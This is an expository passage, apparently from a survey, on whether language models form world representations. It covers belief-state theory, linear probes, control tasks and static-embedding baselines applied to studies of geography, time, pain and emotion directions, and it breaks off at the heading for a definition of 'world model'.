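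Suppose each text contains a list of ten words, a yes-or-no question and its answer, and a predictor counts how often each answer follows the last nine words and the question. The first word, which is outside the predictor's window, is "flip" in half of the texts, and a "flip" there reverses the answer. "Yes" and "no" therefore follow any given nine words equally often. The predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. The loss would be the same with a shorter window or without the list at all.

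Co-occurrence counts don't help either. In lists of two or more words, "flip" appears with "yes" exactly as often as with "no", so it has the same PMI with both answers. A table of whole lists would work, but it would need 1,024 rows for ten-word lists and about a billion for thirty-word lists. It would also have no answer for a list that is missing from the corpus.

A predictor that tracks whether the number of flips so far is odd needs only one bit of memory. It reverses the bit at every "flip" and leaves it alone at every "stay". It gives the correct answer a probability of 1 for a list of any length, so its loss is 0. The bit corresponds to the lamp's current state, which the text doesn't mention between the opening and the answer. The lamp's current state is therefore a latent state, a variable that doesn't appear in the text but determines what is likely to follow.

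"An odd number of flips" is itself a fact about the words in the list, as a sceptic could point out, but it is a different kind of fact from a count of neighbouring words. In this corpus, it happens to match whether the lamp is on. It doesn't give the predictor any idea of light, since the same bit would work for texts about a gate that opens and closes.

### What an optimal predictor has to keep

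The lamp's starting state is known, so the predictor can always be certain. Usually a text leaves some doubt, and the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for every possible state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply the predictor believes anything.

The formula for updating a belief state assumes that a hidden Markov model produces the text. This is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the new belief state after token $x$ is

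$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of $x$ itself, so the same quantities also give the next-token prediction. For the lamp, with "off" listed before "on",

$$T^{(\text{flip})} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(\text{stay})} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

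If the belief state is $(1, 0)$, meaning the lamp is certainly off, a "flip" changes it to $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, and dividing by $\tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $(0, 1)$. The formula also handles indirect evidence. Suppose that in a different corpus the lamp's starting state is unknown, and the word "dark" comes next with probability 0.4 when the lamp is off and 0.1 when it is on. If "dark" appears, the belief state changes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.20, 0.05)$, and division then gives $(0.8, 0.2)$.

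Shai and colleagues take their general result from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that an optimal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that give different probabilities for any future, even if both give the same probabilities for the next token. Halfway through the list, the next word is equally likely to be "flip" or "stay" whether the lamp is on or off. A predictor that drops the lamp's state at that point can predict the next word just as well, but it can't answer the question later.

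The theorem doesn't require an optimal predictor to distinguish a brass lamp from a steel one if no text in the corpus treats them differently. The proof also covers only networks that carry one state forward from token to token, as recurrent networks do. A transformer has access to earlier positions, so it could count the flips when the question comes instead of tracking the lamp throughout the list. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for transformers are much less obvious. They hypothesize that a transformer's layers, taken together, contain the belief state at every position.

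Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from a weaker requirement. A summary $s$ of the text so far is good enough for the next token if

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = p\big(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

In one study, researchers trained small transformers on sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre and width changed from one sequence to the next. A probe on the tenth vector could recover the statistics that summarise the first ten numbers. It could also recover the tenth number, but the other nine only roughly. The vector evidently contained a summary of the sequence rather than a copy.

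### Looking for belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial processes for which they could calculate the correct belief state at every position. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Its possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, inside a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The researchers fitted a linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

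In Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so a model gets the belief state as a by-product of predicting the next token well. The other process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The third bit works like the answer to the lamp question after a list of two words, and no two bits in the sequence are correlated.

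If the model represented only the next token, belief states with the same prediction should lie close together in its activations. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the activations. These matched the distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched those between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31, where 1 is a perfect linear fit and 0 is none. The whole pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. They did not test whether the model uses the pattern to update its predictions.

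*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences of moves (left, right, up or down) by a walker that has to reach a given point on a grid after exactly 20 steps. Once the walker's current position and the number of steps taken are known, its earlier moves give no further help in predicting its later ones.

The first attention layer computes the position in a simple way. It gives roughly equal weight to all the moves so far, so its output is their average. If $\Delta_i$ is the $i$-th move and $\mathbf{x}_t$ the position after $t$ moves, then

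$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \Delta_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}_t}{t}$$

This average and a measure of elapsed time accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations after attention. In one version of the task, obstacles made the next move equally likely to be up or down from each of three squares, although the walker's later options differed between them. The activations for the three squares were still distinct.

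Recurrent networks predicted the moves equally well, and a probe could also recover the position from them, though it was mixed with other information. The study suggests that transformers keep the extra detail because attention needs so little computation to work out the position. The result therefore agrees with the theory, but may have a different cause from the one the theory proposes.

Later work examines how a transformer could handle belief states at a larger scale. Attention processes all positions in parallel, so it can't apply the update formula one token at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention heads carry out a partial version of the update that works in parallel. Another difficulty is the number of states. Ten independent lamps have 1,024 joint states,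 but ten numbers, one per lamp, are enough to represent beliefs about them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that transformers will use this smaller representation, with a separate set of directions in activation space for each independent part. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports such a separation for two processes that influence each other. Replacing the belief about one process in the activations steered that belief individually.

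### From toy processes to language

These transformers learned only from the process under study. Shai and colleagues point out that any source of token sequences is a hidden Markov model if it can have infinitely many states, so the framework alone implies little about English. They also expect the full belief state for ordinary text to be too large to fit in the activations, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

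Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six existing language models without further training. The prompts were 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new, so each language model had to infer the process from the prompt. In the last quarter of the sequences, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, while targeted changes that preserved the right information left accuracy about the same.

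The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted the next letter only about as well as a table based on the last three to five letters. The most recent letters also carry a lot of information about the current belief state, so a high $R^2$ alone doesn't rule out that the activations reflect only a short window of text. But in most cases a decoder trained on the activations predicted the next letter better than the model did, which suggests that the activations contained more information than the model used in its predictions.

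In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea steered its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions formed a ring, and the active one changed to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the steered model and 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

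The probe's fit to the ideal observer's belief state was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction jumped at random instead of moving round a ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit came from detecting each direction's effect on the text, and only a little from learning which direction tends to follow which.

The models differed more in how they arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change of state so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a ring by themselves. In the model trained on the ring, the correct circular order fitted these averages better than any of the other 2,519 orders. In the control models, that order fitted no better than a typical one.

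Commercial models learn from text in which nobody planted a latent variable, and the search for belief states in these models has found little so far. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a search in a large pretrained language model. Prediction and intervention both supported the belief-state interpretation in only one group of features.

### Months on a circle

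Jerpelea's ring resembles one in many language models, where the vectors for the months lie on a circle in calendar order. The vectors for historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. Karkada and colleagues show that static embeddings have the same patterns, so these findings may not be evidence that the models go beyond word statistics.

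Their explanation starts with a symmetry. How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are, so January goes with February about as often as June goes with July. If the PMI values for the twelve months are written in a square table, each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. The patterns that survive such a shift are waves, and the strongest wave rises and falls once a year. Recording a month's place on a wave takes a cosine and a sine, so the vector for month $m$ is approximately

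$$w_m \approx \left(a_1 \cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1 \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2 \cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2 \sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \dots\right)$$

with $a_1$ larger than $a_2$ and so on. The first two numbers place the months on a circle, and the smaller ones add ripples. Years have a similar symmetry, but 1700 is not a neighbour of 2020, so their line stays open. It has small kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about those years disturb the symmetry. In two dimensions, the same reasoning gives the names of US states a map-like arrangement.

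Karkada and colleagues proved these results for static embeddings, not for transformers. They found similar shapes in the hidden activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but the similarity can't establish that the shapes have the same cause in both. One difference is the word "May", which lies off the circle in the Wikipedia vectors because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

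The circle doesn't depend on texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to the value for unrelated words, then computed new static embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. Their summary describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table, not the text. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original entries.

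The missing information was available from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its frequency varies around its average $P(i)$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, then averaging over the year gives

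$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K$ depends only on the time between $t_i$ and $t_j$. The symmetry therefore follows from the latent variable, and it extends to every seasonal word in the vocabulary. Pairs of months make up only 144 of the 625 million entries, so deleting them barely affects the overall pattern. In a much smaller table, ten seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months back in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not do it.

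### Why the alternatives overlap

The circle of months is word statistics in a strict sense, because Karkada and colleagues computed it from co-occurrence counts alone. It also reflects the structure of the year, since the counts have this pattern only because people ski in winter, go to the beach in summer and write about both. Barenholtz's suggestion that place names get similar vectors from shared vocabulary is plausible for the same reason. Those vectors can still reflect facts about the places, because neighbouring places share vocabulary partly because they have weather and language in common.

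Finding a calendar or a map inside a language model is weak evidence that the model goes beyond surface statistics, because static embeddings can also contain any structure that stays the same from text to text, such as the order of the months. They can't contain a state that changes within a text, since the vector for "lamp" is the same whether the lamp is on or off. A representation of a changing state, such as a grid walker's position or the board in a game of Othello, is better evidence.

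## What can be read from hidden activations

Researchers can test whether a hidden activation contains information such as a city's latitude by training a probe to predict the latitude from the activation. If the probe also works for cities it wasn't trained on, the activation must contain information about latitude in some form. Claims that language models contain maps, timelines or emotions often start from such a result. But static embeddings contain some of the same patterns, so a probe's success can have more than one explanation.

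### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They ran place names through the model one at a time and saved the hidden activation at each name's last token in every layer. For $n$ names, each layer of Llama-2-7B gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows and 4,096 columns. A second table, $Y$, lists the true latitude and longitude of each place.

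A linear probe predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one column for latitude and one for longitude, and its predictions are $AW$. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training names. Suppose an activation were a single number, with the values −1, 0 and 1 for three places at latitudes −40, 0 and 40. $A^\top A$ is then 2 and $A^\top Y$ is 80. With $\lambda = 0$ the weight is 40 and the fit is perfect. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 reduces the weight to 20 and shrinks the predictions to −20, 0 and 20. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by checking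 which value worked best on training names left out of the fit.

The last step is to test the probe on names that it has not seen. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives the average latitude for every place scores 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score.

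### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six collections of names. Three contained places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The others contained 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. The table shows how well linear probes trained on activations from a layer 60 per cent of the way through the model did on unseen names.

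| $R^2$ | World | USA | New York | Figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones, which suggests the information is available in linear form. Adding a request for the coordinates to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

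Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict the locations of cities fairly well even if the model had no map of the world. Suppose the activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give the "France" feature weights equal to the latitude and longitude of France's centre, do the same for every other country, and so place each city at the centre of its country. The coordinates would come from the probe's weights, because the model would represent only which country each place is in.

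Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of places from a model's activations, leaving out one whole country, and then tested the probes on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong distance. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole borough of New York, the error was 0.47, barely better than guessing. They called the results weak evidence that the model itself had learned these features, and conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could still explain the results.

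Their overall conclusion was bolder: they wrote that language models possess basic ingredients of a world model. They had begun by asking whether models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and they found evidence for the second. They acknowledged that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, they changed single units inside the network, which is an intervention rather than a decoding result.

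### What control tasks rule out

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

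For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Grandma" might always be tagged as a verb and "makes" as an adjective. Because grammar doesn't predict these tags, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

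A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

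However, selectivity depends on the layer being probed as well as on the probe. A probe can memorise tags only if it can identify a word from its vector, which is easier in some layers than in others. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that replaces the probe with a prompt and reaches about 94 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 74 per cent on random ones. Selectivity would rank this method the worst of those compared, although it compared favourably in other tests in the same paper. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

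The control also has to test for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting their position. For each probe, the researchers therefore trained a second one on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts.

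Memorising is a smaller worry for geography, because a place in the test set is not in the training set. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared their probes with ones trained on randomly permuted targets, and reported the proportion by which the error shrank:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with true targets}}{\text{error with shuffled targets}}$$

If the error is 1,000 km with the true coordinates and 4,000 km with shuffled ones, this comes to 0.75.

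*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is reasonable, since the shuffled-label control rules out that the probe learned the property by itself. But the information could still come from word statistics. The static embedding of "Lyon", for example, may encode the city's latitude because of the words that appear near "Lyon" in other texts, and a probe could correctly find it there.

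### The same probes on static embeddings

To test for this, Barenholtz reran the analysis on the world places and historical figures, using static embeddings instead of Llama's activations. He kept the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. He took three ready-made sets of embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The vector for "Columbia University" is therefore the midpoint between the vectors for "Columbia" and "University", and "Columbia" is also the name of a river and part of the name of a Canadian province.

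These averages predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embedding, and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2-7B reached about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published figures. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model trained on less text, reached 0.74 and 0.70.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that could carry this information. The names of eastern places tend to have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places tend to be close to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places are close to "mozambican" and "dengue". Some of these words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of them is a coordinate. This fits Karkada and colleagues' explanation of maps in static embeddings.

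Researchers already knew that word vectors contain some geographic information. Barenholtz reports that Liétard and colleagues had found that BERT and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec did. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the largest model in that study was hundreds of times smaller than Llama-2-70B. Llama 2 clearly beats averaged word vectors, so the dispute is now about what its advantage consists of.

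Some of the language model's advantage over averaged word vectors could come from working out which place or person a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns that share a name, but a language model can combine the tokens of a name in its layers. Barenholtz therefore tried a third kind of vector, from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. This vector reflects the words around links to the article and the other articles connected with it. Such vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the figures. The table compares all the methods on the test items that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

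| | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
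| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

These items are easier than the full set for every method, so the scores are a little higher than those above. On year of death, the difference between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error. On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in $R^2$, but their median error is twice Pythia's, which is about 1,200 km. $R^2$ gives most weight to the largest errors, so Pythia must make some very bad predictions along with many good ones.

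The entity vectors also have an advantage over the language models. Barenholtz gives the probe the vector of the correct article, while a language model gets only the name and has to work out which place or person it refers to. Wikipedia2Vec also learned from Wikipedia, which is where the place names come from. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and calls the entity vectors an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the referent is known, but not that a language model gets there in the same way. Finding the referent may be a large part of what its layers do. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's input embeddings over all the tokens of a name, the probes did only about as well as on the averaged word vectors, so the rest of Llama's accuracy comes from its layers.

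### Countries, centuries and the order within them

Barenholtz argues that Llama's remaining advantage comes mostly from sorting places and people into broad groups. A predictor that is given each place's correct country, and always outputs that country's average coordinates, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96. For historical figures, a predictor given the correct century reaches 1.00 after rounding. Word statistics could supply this knowledge, since places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from the same century are linked to the same events.

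But these figures also mean that almost any improvement in $R^2$ has to come from better sorting by country or century. Even a perfect map would raise the score mainly by putting places in the right country. The order of places within a country is more informative. Barenholtz measured it by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe; for longitude, 0.23 and 0.05. On the places with entity vectors, those vectors reached 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude, compared with 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama. Llama does better than both, but if it has a map, the probe recovers an imprecise one. No method put people in a meaningful order within a century.

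A further analysis by Barenholtz suggests that the probe itself causes part of the blur. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A plausible reason is that the original probe used its weights mainly to separate countries, since that reduces the error most. When he also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama's activations contain more detailed geography than the standard probe finds, and most of this detail cannot be linearly predicted from averaged word vectors. The same analysis found very little order within centuries.

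Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and every method then failed to locate places on them. Llama's $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the averaged word vectors did worse. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama's typical longitude error was around 150 degrees, so the probe put many American places on the other side of the world.

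This is weaker evidence against a map than it may seem. A linear probe trained without the Americas has very few examples that far west, so it cannot learn that longitude continues there. Even if a model contained a good map, the probe would have to learn how the model's coordinates correspond to degrees. Leaving out a period of history hurt the language models less. When Barenholtz left out each of five blocks of death years in turn, Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero.

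Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even on new items, doesn't show whether language models' advantage comes from a richer encoding of word associations or from something of a different kind. He writes that his comparisons can't fully separate the two either, and he does not claim that the models lack internal models of the world. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, so larger ones may order places better. His static vectors are also a weak test of what word associations can do, because averaging them ignores word order and context.

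His results do undermine Gurnee and Tegmark's initial choice between word statistics and a world model. Word statistics can reflect the real world, as with the circle of months, so finding real-world structure in a model's activations doesn't rule out word statistics as the explanation.

### Pain

Researchers have also decoded properties that are harder to define than latitude. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Their main stimuli were 200 short texts, each ending in "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger. The other half described fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations or neutral events, which each share some feature with pain but are not pain.

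Their probe is simpler than ridge regression. They averaged the activations for the pain texts, subtracted the average for the controls, and removed the directions in which the controls varied most. This gives a single direction $v$. A new text with activation $h$ gets the score $h \cdot v$, which should be high if the text is about pain. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a random pain text scores higher than a random control, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

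The AUC on texts left out of the calculation was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had tried simple keyword counts, which reached only 0.73, but this ruled out only keywords as an explanation, not the vocabulary as a whole.

The static vectors also reproduced the language models' results on how pain relates to fear. In the language models, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a direction for fear, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Tagliabue and colleagues realised that the similarity was low partly because their method had subtracted fearful texts from the pain direction. When they measured both directions against neutral texts instead, it rose to 0.58. For the static vectors, Barenholtz found values near zero with the first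 method and between 0.54 and 0.61 with the second.

The language models did better in other respects. Their pain directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, while the static directions did so only weakly, with an AUC of about 0.7. The models' pain directions also overlapped more with sadness than the static ones did.

Tagliabue and colleagues replied in the third version of their paper, dated October 2026, and credited Barenholtz with inspiring the new tests. They built pain directions from four sets of static embeddings and confirmed that these directions separate pain texts from controls. But they argue that a difference in meaning between two sets of sentences is enough to produce this separation, and that a substitute for the pain direction should also share its other properties.

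The most important of these comes from 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, threatens or manipulates the model, and in others the user describes their own grief, illness or abuse. The table gives the average scores on the pain direction, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| | 25 language models | GloVe, 100 numbers | GloVe, 300 numbers | word2vec | fastText |
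|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| The user's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.01 | +0.48 |
| Difference | +1.03 | +0.06 | +0.30 | +0.16 | −0.44 |

Harm aimed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 language models, but with the static vectors, the difference was small or reversed. The two kinds of conversation also use different words, since gaslighting and a broken arm share little vocabulary. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example. The average score for insults fell from +0.58 to +0.12, and scores for two other kinds of hostility fell by similar amounts. Each drop appeared in at least 22 of the 25 models. Scores on the fear direction fell by only about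 0.2.

The rewritten test has two weaknesses. A user who says "I'm an idiot" may also sound unhappy, which by itself lowers the score, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. The pronoun also changed, so the wording was not identical. Still, the result is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, because nearly all the words stayed the same. The activations seem to depend on who the words are aimed at, which a model has to work out from context.

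Tagliabue and colleagues leave open whether the direction represents the model's own pain. The effect persisted when they swapped the roles of user and assistant, and it hardly changed when they gave the model another identity, such as a nurse or a talking teapot. It shrank to about a fifth of its size when they presented the same lines as dialogue between two characters in a book. They consider these results consistent with a direction that tracks whoever is about to reply, although they can't tell whether the models took on the identities.

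### Emotions

In a study from Anthropic, which develops Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They reported that the resulting directions track the emotional content of a conversation and influence what the model writes. They did not claim that Claude feels anything, as *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes in assessing the study.

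The writer was instructed not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so that the text would capture the concept of the emotion rather than the word for it. Barenholtz doubted that this was enough. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention arrest, unemployment and divorce, words that often appear near it in other texts.

The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. He held back a quarter of the topics for testing. Averaged word vectors assigned the test stories to the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing and 11 per cent for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Directions built only from the static vectors of the twelve emotion words still reached 28 to 33 per cent. In a test on Reddit comments,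 removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. These results show that a ban on naming the emotion leaves plenty of information in the remaining words, but they don't measure how well Claude would do on the same stories.

A language model's embedding table can serve as a similar control. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the Anthropic method on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 stories. He compared the pattern of similarities among the emotions in layer 31 of 46 with the pattern in the input embeddings, averaged over each story before any layer had run. The two patterns correlated at 0.88, so much of the structure was already present in the embeddings, though not all of it. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026)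 extends the analysis to six models and finds that the input embeddings correlate moderately with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, but only weakly with ratings of how intense it is.

### Stimuli that a lexicon cannot sort

If a probe predicts a property on new items but fails on shuffled labels, the activations contain information about that property, and a weighted sum of them is enough to extract it. This is useful for monitoring a model and for deciding where to look next. But it doesn't show that the model uses the property, or that its layers computed it, since the information may already have been present in the input words.

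Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to the result for static embeddings on the same items. They would also state how large the model's advantage is and whether it reflects finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure. The comparison is easy to run and needs no access to the model. It is most informative when the wording of the test items points to the wrong answer, for instance with places whose names suggest the wrong part of the world.

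Another option is to probe for a property that only the context determines. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) arranges fruits on a graph and gives a language model only a list of random walks from fruit to fruit. A probe then tries to recover the arrangement from the activations. The arrangement exists only in the prompt, so no static embedding contains it. The model could still partly reconstruct the arrangement from which fruits follow each other in the list, so this design rules out word associations from the training text as an explanation, but not simple statistics of the prompt.

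Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz writes that averaged word vectors can't address such scenarios, and that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from them and from interventions. A pair of sentences about a pie shows how strict the test can be:

- The recipe says 40 minutes, and the pie has been in the oven for 80.
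- The recipe says 80 minutes, and the pie has been in the oven for 40.

The sentences "The pie needed 40 minutes and baked for 90" and "The pie needed 90 minutes and baked for 40" contain the same words, but the first pie is probably burnt and the second is not done. The averages of their static word vectors are identical, so a probe on those averages can only guess which pie is burnt. A probe on a language model's activations could succeed, but only if the layers had combined each number with its place in the sentence. To rule out a memorised list of number pairs, researchers would test the probe on times missing from its training examples.

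## When a readable variable counts as a model of the world

Even if a probe can tell the burnt pie from the unfinished one, the language model may not use that information when it writes the next sentence. Researchers therefore disagree about when a readable variable counts as a "world model". Li and colleagues propose a definition whose conditions can be tested separately in experiments.

### The definition

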